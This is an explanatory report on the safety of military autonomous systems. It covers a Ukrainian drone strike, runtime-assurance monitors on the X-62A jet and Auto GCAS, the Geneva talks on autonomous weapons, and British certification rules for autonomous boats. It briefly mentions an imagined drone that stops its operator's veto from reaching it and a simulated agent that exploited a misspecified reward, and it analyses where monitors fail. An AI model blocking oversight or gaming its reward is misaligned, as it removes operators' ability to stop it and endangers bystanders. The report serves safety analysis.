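The flight path did fail. Finding a target in a camera image does not by itself provide a safe route to it. Nobody has published the real distances, but in an invented example where a building 27 metres high stands 60 metres in front of a tank, a drone has to come down at more than 24 degrees to clear the roof and hit the tank. A pilot watching live video might have seen the wall in time, although remotely piloted drones also hit buildings.

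The decision to launch matters most in explaining the deaths. The operators sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city. Had it flown perfectly, it would probably have exploded among propane tanks where people work and buy fuel, and it might have killed more than three people. With better flight software, the weapon would have exploded somewhere else, but the attack would still not have been safe for civilians.

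Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said of the drones, "Machines are making decisions to strike." The drones did choose the final aim point, but people had already decided to attack the petrol station. Only the collision with the apartment building was an accident in the safety sense, because the rest of the flight went roughly as the operators intended.

### Disobedience and the lack of any recall

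In Hamilton's imagined scenario, an operator could veto a strike, but the drone stopped the veto from reaching it. The Molniya's designers had left out the radio link, so nobody could call it off after launch. Its operators expected the software to choose the aim point, so that choice was not rogue behaviour.

The operators may nevertheless have known little about what would happen. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Like the drone, an artillery shell cannot be called back, but it flies for a short time towards a point that somebody chose. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs more than eight minutes to cover 14 kilometres. In that time a family could drive into a petrol station, and nobody on the Russian side would see them or be able to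 stop the strike.

Russia and Ukraine more often use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a target, and the software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds. A last-mile drone may therefore also be impossible to recall, but only for seconds rather than minutes, and only after a person has seen the target.

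Armies have a strong reason to give up the radio link between drone and operator, because jamming along the front stops many radio-controlled drones before they reach their targets. A drone without a link also does not reveal its operator's location. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its $150 targeting module multiplies hit rates by two to five. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will lead armies to remove humans from targeting completely.

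Changing the scoring rule might fix Hamilton's drone, but it would not restore a missing control link. Designers can limit a weapon that nobody can recall in other ways, such as confining it to a set area, making it disarm itself after a set time, or training it to abandon an attack when it detects people. These limits could protect bystanders elsewhere if the drone strayed. At Zaporizhzhia, the first two would have made little difference, because the operators wanted the drone to go to the petrol station.

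### The Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target with no person involved in either step. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons uses almost the same wording, according to Hindustan Times. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, but the laws of war apply to them, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

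From 16 to 21 November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". Because the convention works by consensus, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains, any one country can block an agreement.

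The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. If the Molniya was targeting propane tanks, the ban on targeting people would not cover it, and states would have to argue about whether it was unpredictable.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows a person's choice, so the software may be the only difference. Hindustan Times points out that inspectors would probably have to get the evidence from wreckage after an attack. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the software because it was unencrypted, but it would be easy to encrypt the software on future drones.

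## The X-62A: flying a learned pilot inside fixed safety limits

Colonel Hamilton's imagined drone raised the question of why designers would rely on penalty points when they could put a fixed boundary around the software. The US Air Force has tried such a boundary on a real jet, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023, machine-learned agents flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Older software with no learned parts monitored the X-62A and could disconnect the agents if they flew it too close to a limit.

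The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California uses its X-62A, also called VISTA, to test control systems because the jet can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to The Air Current, engineers gave it more computing power in 2022 so that it could run learned models, but left its late-1990s system of "safety trips" unchanged. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet nears one, a trip disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and transfers control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the learned models "completely unproven robots" but said every test flight was low-risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

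### Twenty-one flights

The flights were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had started in simulators and included the AlphaDogfight contest. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first real flights, in December 2022. Four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) supplied agents, which fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) was using the same jet to test its own agents for long-range combat. It counts 12 flights for the two programmes between 1 and 16 December. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes.

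DefenseScoop (2024) gives DARPA's total as 21 flights by September 2023, when the agents first flew against a real opponent. They flew defensively at first, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the school's deputy commandant says the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was presumably their combined closing speed. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says the rules included breaking off a fight if the jets dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of each other.

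At that closing speed, the gap between two jets shrinks from 2,000 feet to 1,000 feet in 0.6 seconds. A safety pilot could barely react in that time, so preventing a collision had to depend mainly on keeping the jets on paths that would not cross.

The safety pilots apparently never had to take over. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports for the Air Force that the pilots never used the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, said pilots had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Neither statement covers the automatic safety trips, and no count of those appears to be public.

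Twenty-one flights is also a small sample. By the 3/n rule, it excludes only a takeover rate worse than about one flight in seven, and even that assumes the software stayed the same. But engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

Officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the AI had won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that testers could fly such agents safely in air combat.

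### From simulation to flight

The agents learned to dogfight through reinforcement learning in billions of simulated engagements. In simulation they consistently beat human pilots, but Hefron said the early simulators had no rule against overloading the airframe. An agent could have won with a turn that would break a real F-16. This was a reward misspecification like those in Hamilton's story, and engineers corrected it by adding structural limits before the flights began.

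Other differences appeared only in the air. DARPA acknowledged some after the first flights but did not describe them. Shield AI gives an example. Its agents had to win more than 90% of the simulated fights they started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly they flew. Even so, pilots on early flights found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance. Engineers built it into the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

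Engineers could not have found this problem by checking the agent against its specification, because nobody had specified how fast it should close in. It took an experienced pilot to notice that something was wrong. The safety trips made it less dangerous to find such problems in flight.

### How runtime assurance works

The safety trips are a form of runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), an Air Force-led tutorial, explains the general method. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, sends a command such as "roll left at 60 degrees per second". A monitor uses the aircraft's current position, speed and attitude to work out whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out the command. If it could, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a backup controller flies a simple recovery manoeuvre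 that engineers have checked by conventional methods.

A vehicle that has broken no limit may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. They call the states in which no limit is currently broken the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before the vehicle leaves the safe set.

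For an aircraft, the complete safe set is hard to calculate in advance. A practical alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state many times a second. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and ends up in a condition known to be safe, such as level flight, the real aircraft can still recover. The primary controller may continue only if the aircraft will still pass this test at the next check.

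### A worked example

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at a constant 200 metres per second, and its backup manoeuvre is a 5 g pull-up that takes one second to begin. The minimum height at which the monitor must act is

*h* = *vt* sin *θ* + *v*²(1 − cos *θ*) / [(*n* − 1)*g*] + margin,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay, *θ* the dive angle, *n* the pull-up in g, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared.

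The first term is the height lost during the delay. The aircraft descends at half its speed, since sin 30° is 0.5, so it loses 100 metres in one second. The second term is the height lost in the pull-up. The wings produce 5 g, but about 1 g of that offsets gravity. The remaining 4 g bends the flight path into a curve with a radius of about 1,020 metres, and levelling out from 30 degrees along that curve takes another 137 metres. The monitor must therefore act above about 240 metres, plus a margin. At 150 metres, a crash would be unavoidable even though the aircraft had not yet broken any limit.

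| Case | Lost during delay | Lost in pull-up | Minimum height before margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s, 30-degree dive, 1-second delay, 5 g | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m |
| Delay of 2 seconds | 200 m | 137 m | 337 m |
| Pull-up of 3 g | 100 m | 273 m | 373 m |
| Speed of 300 m/s | 150 m | 308 m | 458 m |
| Dive of 60 degrees | 173 m | 510 m | 683 m |

The margin has to cover errors in the height reading, the terrain map and the prediction itself, as well as the aircraft's descent between checks. With a monitor that runs ten times a second, the aircraft in the first row falls 10 metres between checks.

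A large margin can make the monitor take over unnecessarily. If a pilot on a practice bombing run plans to start pulling out at 300 metres, a monitor with a 100-metre margin will take over at 337 metres, just before the pilot would have recovered anyway. With a 30-metre margin it would not interfere, but a hill missing from the map would be more dangerous.

### Why the monitor makes assurance easier

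Engineers must retest a neural network each time they retrain it, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace the agent and keep their evidence about the monitor. This let the X-62A fly with thousands of changed lines of code, and an AFRL official said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours.

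The monitor also reduces the amount of testing needed. If a learned pilot gives a disastrous command once every 100 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000, the aircraft will crash from this cause once per million hours. Showing that rate by flying would take about 3 million hours without a crash. Showing that the monitor misses no more than one command in 10,000 takes about 30,000 dangerous commands without a miss, and testers can produce those on purpose in a simulator. The results would depend on the simulator's accuracy, and the calculation fails if the learned pilot tends to make its worst errors in the same conditions in which the monitor is likely to miss them.

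Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller and present runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence, not a replacement for it.

### The collision-avoidance system already in service

Air forces already rely on a system of this kind to protect human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

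In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by about 2019, when more than 600 of the jets carried it. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The page also quotes Tucker Hamilton, then a lieutenant colonel testing the F-35, as saying "Auto GCAS saves lives." Four years later, Hamilton told the story of the rogue drone.

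AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves alone cannot confirm that figure, because 12 successes out of 12 would rule out only a failure rate above about one in four. A proper test would also count the crashes that Auto GCAS should have prevented but did not. Still, each save was a real emergency in which the aircraft would probably have been lost, so this is better evidence than exists for most systems in this field.

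There appears to be no public count of false activations. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, rank preventing these "nuisance" activations above recovering the aircraft. Pilots may switch the system off if it keeps taking control when the aircraft is in no danger, and it then can't protect them in a real emergency. The Watchkeeper crews had switched off their automatic checks for much the same reason. Edwards Air Force Base reports that from 2010 onwards engineers adjusted the flight-path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and height buffers to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations.

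The Air Force has since put Auto GCAS on the F-35. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Blending the pilot's commands with the backup's

A safety trip is abrupt. Gray called the experience "disconcerting", because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse. It also ends the manoeuvre, which would be a serious drawback in combat. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

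command = (1 − *w*) × pilot + *w* × backup, where *w* = *e*^(−*βm*).

Here *m* is the smallest safety margin the software predicts along the backup manoeuvre, and *β* sets how sharply the software intervenes. Far from any limit, *w* is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe set, *w* is 1 and the backup has full control. If a pilot near an altitude ceiling commands 3 g while the backup commands 1 g, a *w* of 0.5 produces 2 g and a *w* of 0.9 produces 1.2 g.

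The backup was a 180-degree turn at constant height. Over five flights and 14 tests, a human pilot tried to break through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence and a limit of 4 g. The aircraft never crossed the altitude limits or the geofence, but it exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup.

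Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and describe the system's safety guarantees as formal. The guarantees are proofs about a model that treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points in the direction of flight. The small overshoots show that a proof about the model may not hold exactly for the aircraft. They were harmless here, and a wider margin would have absorbed them, but someone has to work out how wide it should be. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that sells safety software for robots, and so has a commercial interest in the method.

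No AI pilot took part in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network in control, with a similar monitor steering the X-62A away from an approaching aircraft, but only in simulation. Having a person try to break the limits is a demanding test, but a learned agent may find combinations of commands that a person would not think of.

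### What a monitor cannot check

Runtime assurance works for limits that engineers can write down and the aircraft can sense, such as height, speed, g-force and position. A rule such as "attack only enemy aircraft" is harder to enforce because it is hard to sense whether an aircraft is an enemy. A monitor on a Patriot battery would have had the same radar track and missing reply from the Tornado as the computer that misidentified it. A monitor could also enforce a list of protected sites, but the list might be wrong. At Minab, the targeting database reportedly still listed the school as a military facility.

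Tactics are hard to cover for a different reason. A monitor can keep two jets 1,000 feet apart during a head-on gun attack, but it cannot judge whether the attack is worth the risk. The safe set for avoiding another aircraft also depends on what that aircraft's pilot does next, whereas the ground does not move. Two jets 2,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 1,200 miles per hour will meet in 1.1 seconds. Even if one instantly turned away at 5 g, it would move only about 30 metres off its path in that time. The monitor would therefore have to act much earlier, based on a guess about what the other pilot will do.

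Limits can also conflict. A level turn works well for avoiding a geofence over flat desert but could be fatal in a narrow valley, where the only escape might be to climb. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the wings' angle to the airflow, because the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers included, and avoiding one of these can lead the aircraft into another that they left out.

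The monitor also needs correct data. On 6 May 2023 an F-16 lost part of its electrical power about 11 seconds after taking off into cloud from Osan Air Base in South Korea. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the power loss corrupted the navigation data and that Auto GCAS reported a failure. The pilot's main horizon display kept moving and gave no warning that it was wrong. The pilot became disoriented and ejected 710 feet above the ground, and the aircraft was destroyed.

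Auto GCAS did not cause that crash, and reporting a failure was better than pulling up according to a false horizon. But it was unavailable when a disoriented pilot needed it. If a learned pilot and its monitor use the same navigation unit, a single fault can both mislead the pilot and disable the monitor. Separate sensors would reduce that risk.

A monitor could also fail if its figure for the aircraft's weight were wrong, which is one possible reading of the YFQ-42A's "miscalculation". If the aircraft in the worked example were 25% heavier than the monitor's figure, the lift that should produce 5 g would produce only 4 g. The pull-up would then take 182 metres instead of 137, so a margin of less than 45 metres would not be enough.

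The hardest problem for uncrewed aircraft is flying safely after the monitor intervenes. On the X-62A, a safety trip passes control to a human pilot in the cockpit. A drone has no pilot aboard, so its backup must fly until the learned pilot can safely resume or the aircraft lands. The backup therefore needs to be a dependable autopilot, but the YFQ-42A crash was blamed on that aircraft's autopilot.

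### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The early tests took place in easy conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a flight test of a neural-network wingman, assumed daylight, no enemy interference and planned scenarios. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A itself for lacking real sensors, contested conditions and uncooperative opponents. Testers have since dealt with part of that criticism.

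In an April 2026 test called Have Heat, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Earlier agents had received simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-flown intercepts in eight flights but not how many the agent attempted. Real sensor data can be late, noisy or missing, so this was a harder test of whether behaviour learned in simulation transfers to real flight, although the T-38 was not trying to deceive the sensor.

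Lockheed Martin had also tested an agent that evades missiles. The Aviationist (2026) reports that students at the Test Pilot School flew it through more than 100 test points after billions of simulated missions. The students gave feedback on new software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. The software could complement the safety trips, because an agent may start behaving strangely well before the aircraft nears a limit. The company described the transfer from simulation as robust, but published no error figures.

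A parallel test in April, Have Holidays, tested an outside supplier's agent and stricter rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits their users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The X-62A is also getting a new radar and more computing power. Shpodareva reports that the Air Force had planned to choose three research scenarios for its flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, and received more than 30 proposals.

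More significantly, the X-62A is no longer the only such jet. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July that flights had begun under VENOM, a programme that modifies ordinary F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. A fleet can build up flying hours faster than one aircraft. Because individual jets differ, testing an agent on several will also show whether it has learned to fly F-16s in general or only the one it practised on.

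## British rules for military AI and the standards still missing

The X-62A had a safety pilot in the cockpit who could take over from the learned agent, but an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to do this. For the Royal Navy, this is an administrative problem as well as a practical one, because the Navy certifies equipment and people separately, and software that steers a boat is equipment that does a person's job.

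### Who answers for the risk

In British defence, a duty holder is the named person legally and personally answerable for risk to life from an activity. The armed forces introduced duty holders after Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people aboard died.

*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes how the Navy manages safety risks. A duty holder must make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the burden of going further would far outweigh the benefit. The more serious the remaining risk to life, the more senior the duty holder who has to accept it. A ship's commanding officer can accept minor risks but must refer major ones to someone more senior. In an emergency, the officer may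 knowingly break a safety rule without asking permission, but is accountable for doing so.

Before accepting a risk, a duty holder needs to know that the equipment is "safe to operate" and that its crew can "operate safely". The platform authority, the engineering team responsible for a type of vessel, makes the case that the equipment is safe, and the Naval Authority, which certifies British military vessels, checks that case. Training schools prepare and examine the crew, and the commanding officer makes sure the crew follows the rules. Similarly, a civilian car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence.

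*Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a handgun. Certificates for its design and maintenance show that the gun is safe to operate, and a trained soldier decides when to pull the trigger. If software in the gun made that decision, the certificates would not cover it and there would be no soldier to examine.

A boat that steers itself has the same problem. Software that holds a heading chosen by a sailor is ordinary equipment, but deciding whether to give way to a ferry takes judgement. On a crewed boat, the Navy trains the person at the helm to make that decision. If a neural network makes it, there is nobody to train, and Spayne and colleagues argue that the training schools are not equipped to judge the data the network learned from. Equipment engineers' usual software checks do not fill the gap, because the network's decisions are too hard to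 predict.

The same boat can also change modes during a voyage. If responsibility for avoiding collisions depends on the mode, it passes from one organisation to another whenever somebody switches modes.

### A proposed third category

Spayne and colleagues propose adding a third approval, "safe to operate itself safely", to the existing ones, to cover decisions that a machine makes on its own. The hull and engine would still need certificates, and anyone who might have to take control in an emergency would still need training. The new work would mainly be checking the training data and monitoring how the system behaves at sea.

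Their method has eight layers, from individual computations to the effect on communities where the system operates, and six steps, from preparing the organisation to disposing of the system. Assessors would consider every layer at every step, which makes 48 combinations. At one step they would ask whether the system needs to be autonomous at all, given the cost. A system that passed would get interim approval for a particular environment, then full approval after a long record of safe performance.

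The proposal does not specify how long that record should be. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure would rule out only rates worse than about one every 330 hours. The method also sends data collected at sea back to the developers to improve the system, but if they retrain the network, much of the safety record belongs to an earlier version.

The proposal is based on a review of existing assurance methods and 20 interviews with people in the ministry and industry. Most interviewees confused automation with autonomy, even though they had detailed knowledge of systems such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that tracks and fires at incoming missiles. This suggests that the people who would apply a new category do not yet agree on what it covers. But some of the confusion may reflect different definitions of autonomy. Spayne and colleagues call a system autonomous only if it uses AI,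 whereas the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon by who selects and attacks the target, so its definition could include Phalanx.

The interviewees agreed that operators should be able to raise or lower a system's level of autonomy. Some described developers of ships and cars who had left out manual controls and then had to add them or abandon their trials.

Spayne and colleagues describe their conclusions as preliminary and were still validating the method through interviews when they wrote the conference paper. Interviews can show whether duty holders and engineers find the method workable, but not whether it would detect a dangerous boat. A better test would apply the old and new methods to a boat with known faults and compare the results.

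The Navy funded this research and Spayne is a serving warrant officer, but the findings are unfavourable to the Navy's plans. The researchers concluded in 2024 that buying systems for widespread use that would normally operate autonomously was "unviable at this time".

### Certifying the autonomous Pacific 24

The Pacific 24 is a small, fast boat that British warships carry. NavyX, the Navy's unit for trying out new technology, fitted one with an autonomy package so it could run without a crew. In October 2023 the Naval Authority certified it for experiments in limited areas, at Degree 3 on the four-point autonomy scale of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency. *Certifying for Operate Safely*, by Baker and Balfour, describes the process from the platform authority's side.

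The name "Degree 3 autonomy" is misleading, because the IMO defines it as remote control with nobody aboard. The ship makes its own decisions only at Degree 4. Spayne and colleagues use a different scale, on which degree 3 means a system that operates by itself within a defined environment. Two engineers could therefore agree that a boat is "Degree 3" but mean different levels of autonomy.

NavyX first had to define what the boat would and would not do. Baker and Balfour contrast the boat's narrow permission with that of a Type 23 frigate, which is allowed to carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots in the roughest seas on a broad range of military operations. They suspect that certifiers demand more of crewless boats because certifiers do not trust them. That may be partly true, but a frigate also has a trained crew who can handle situations that nobody specified in advance, and navies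 have centuries of experience with crewed ships.

The boat needed two civilian certificates. One, under the British code for workboats, covered things like structure and stability. The other came from Lloyd's Register, which inspects and classifies ships, and covered the uncrewed systems. According to Baker and Balfour, certificates of the second type mainly establish that a boat starts and stops on command. They do not cover how far it travels before stopping or how far away it can identify another object, so many naval certifiers give them little weight.

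A panel of specialists also compiled a hazard log, which sets out what could cause each accident, how likely and severe it would be, and what would prevent it. The panel had to repeat this work for each degree of autonomy. When nobody is aboard, the people at risk in a collision are those on other vessels, a risk that the analysis of the crewed boat had not examined closely.

The main technical safeguard was an emergency stop that switched off the automation if the radio link failed or an operator commanded it. Good design can only partly reduce the danger to other vessels, so the boat also had to stay in controlled areas marked by a geofence. When it ran by remote control with people aboard (Degree 2), the procedures required two people to be there, one to press the emergency stop and a second in case the first fell overboard or was injured.

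The two sides of the Navy's system then disagreed about who should show that other vessels would be safe. At Degrees 1 and 2 this was the operators' job, but at Degree 3 the certifiers asked the platform authority to do it. Baker and Balfour think the platform authority should show that the boat behaves predictably and has adequate safeguards, while operators remain responsible for where and how they use it. This division makes sense for remote control, because an operator can still see a ferry and stop the boat. It is less convincing for a Degree 4 boat, whose software may decide how to respond to the ferry before any operator notices it. Baker and Balfour also worked for the organisations that would have less to prove under their scheme.

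They also had a stronger complaint, about the regulators who came to watch NavyX's demonstrations. NavyX had written success criteria, but the regulators had no specific criteria of their own, so the engineers could not know in advance what would satisfy them.

The Naval Authority has certified more than 50 Degree 3 boats, according to its deputy head, Bain (2025), in *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*. The paper describes three routes to Degree 4. One lets a boat steer itself as long as no other vessel is within 3 nautical miles, or it can show that it keeps a predicted passing distance from other traffic. If either condition fails, a person must be able to take direct control. Another route lets the boat operate among other vessels if it can detect uncharted objects at an "adequate range" or work out how close it will pass to them. Bain's description of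 this route gives no figure for an adequate range.

### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive for all staff who develop or use AI, in anything from weapons to personnel software. It directs existing organisations to extend the checks they already make and does not create a third category. A "must" in it is compulsory and a "should" is recommended practice.

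Each major part of the ministry, such as the Navy or the procurement agency, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must also send the ministry an annual statement that its use of AI is ethical, backed by evidence that auditors can check. Every project must assess its ethical risks, including physical harm, and the risk rating determines who can approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
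|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry running the project, which may delegate the decision |

The rating measures residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose a team rates a drone boat's risk as severe, then adds a human supervisor and lowers the rating to moderate. The decision to approve it then moves from the top of the ministry to the Navy. If the supervisor misses half the failures the team expected them to catch, the boat is more dangerous than its rating suggests, and someone too junior has approved it.

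To meet the evidence requirements, a team must define the conditions in which the AI will work, set performance targets, and show that the AI meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk. The team must test the system throughout those conditions, including at the edges, and show that it behaves safely beyond them. For learned components, the team must keep the data for training, testing and independent checking separate, and record where the data came from. After retraining, it must test old behaviour as well as new. Once the AI is in service, somebody must monitor its performance and check that its surroundings still match the approved conditions. If the AI behaves unacceptably, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

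Testing Watchkeeper at the limits of its operating conditions might have exposed its trouble with low cloud. But JSP 936 covers only AI, and Watchkeeper ran on fixed, hand-written rules, so the directive would probably not have applied to it, or to Patriot. Software of this kind was behind most of the accidents described so far.

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that engineers often cannot trace a requirement through to the detailed workings of machine learning, according to a passage in AGORA's archive copy of *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024). When they cannot, the team must show that the training method and data together meet the requirement's intent, but the ministry does not prescribe how to show this.

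The directive leaves many other decisions to judgement. It sets no failure rate, number of test hours or minimum level of confidence. Whoever owns the risk decides whether there is enough evidence. Teams "should", but need not, provide measurements of how much of the intended conditions their tests covered. A project that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. The ministry also says some uses of AI will be too hard to assure and must not go ahead, but gives no test for recognising them.

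Some of this vagueness is unavoidable because the same directive covers both a personnel chatbot and a missile. As one general standard, the ministry suggests that AI replacing a person may only need to be as safe as that person was. To apply this standard to an autonomous boat, the Navy would need to know how often its human helmsmen collide with other vessels in similar waters.

A second part of the directive was supposed to provide detailed guidance. It includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl, the toolkit is not available to the public, so outsiders can read the ministry's requirements but not how its staff are meant to score a risk.

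### Progress since the directive

*Laying the Groundwork*, a progress report published by the Ministry of Defence in October 2025, described the ministry's work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". All 17 of the ministry's component organisations had appointed a senior officer for AI, and more than half had introduced ethics training or guidance. Every officer's statement mentioned the shortage of qualified people, which the ministry called its most significant challenge. The ministry was still turning the policy into guidance for particular uses.

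According to the ministry, the new officers set up governance and promote good practice, but they do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for assuring individual ones. They therefore do not fill the gap that Spayne and colleagues identified, and nobody yet has the job of examining the machine as the Navy examines a helmsman.

The progress report is also weak evidence about safety. It summarises statements that the organisations wrote about themselves, and it gives no count of systems approved, rejected or withdrawn. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check the ministry's conclusion that governance has kept pace with the use of AI.

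No successor appears to have come out in 2026. JSP 936 was due for review within two years, by November 2026, and there is no sign of a revised edition either. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a discussion that December about updating JSP 936. The panel's outside experts wanted more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI, but also warned about automation bias and asked for ways for people to disagree with a machine. They had last met in February and asked to meet more often.

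Six months later the ministry's leaders wrote to all staff urging them to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. In the letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they promised a new strategic approach, a legal and ethical framework, and work with the AI Security Institute on evaluating "any model, from any supplier for any task". The strategic approach does not appear to have been published. Evaluating a model would also address only some of the risks of a drone boat. The June 2025 towing accident in California, for example, involved a remote command, a safety lock and a towline.

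The leaders also want staff to move away from scepticism about AI, and their letter does not distinguish between office tasks and supervising weapons. Less scepticism may be harmless in someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails, but someone supervising a weapon needs to be sceptical as part of the job.

### Which standards exist

JSP 936 leaves technical detail to separate standards, many of which predate AI or remain unfinished. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) reviews the maritime ones. Britain's main defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, does not address AI. Its companion for software, Def Stan 00-055, covers machine learning but no other kind of AI. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published advice on AI in safety functions in 2024, but as a technical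 report, not a standard.

The IMO is writing a code for autonomous ships, but its timetable keeps slipping. In 2024 Baker and Balfour expected a mandatory code in 2028, but in 2025 Barker and colleagues expected it by 2032. The code builds on the international convention on safety at sea, which exempts warships, so the code would apply to a navy only if the navy chose to adopt it. The collision regulations already apply to warships. Bain says a crewless naval boat must comply with them if it could endanger other mariners, and must have a competent person supervising it.

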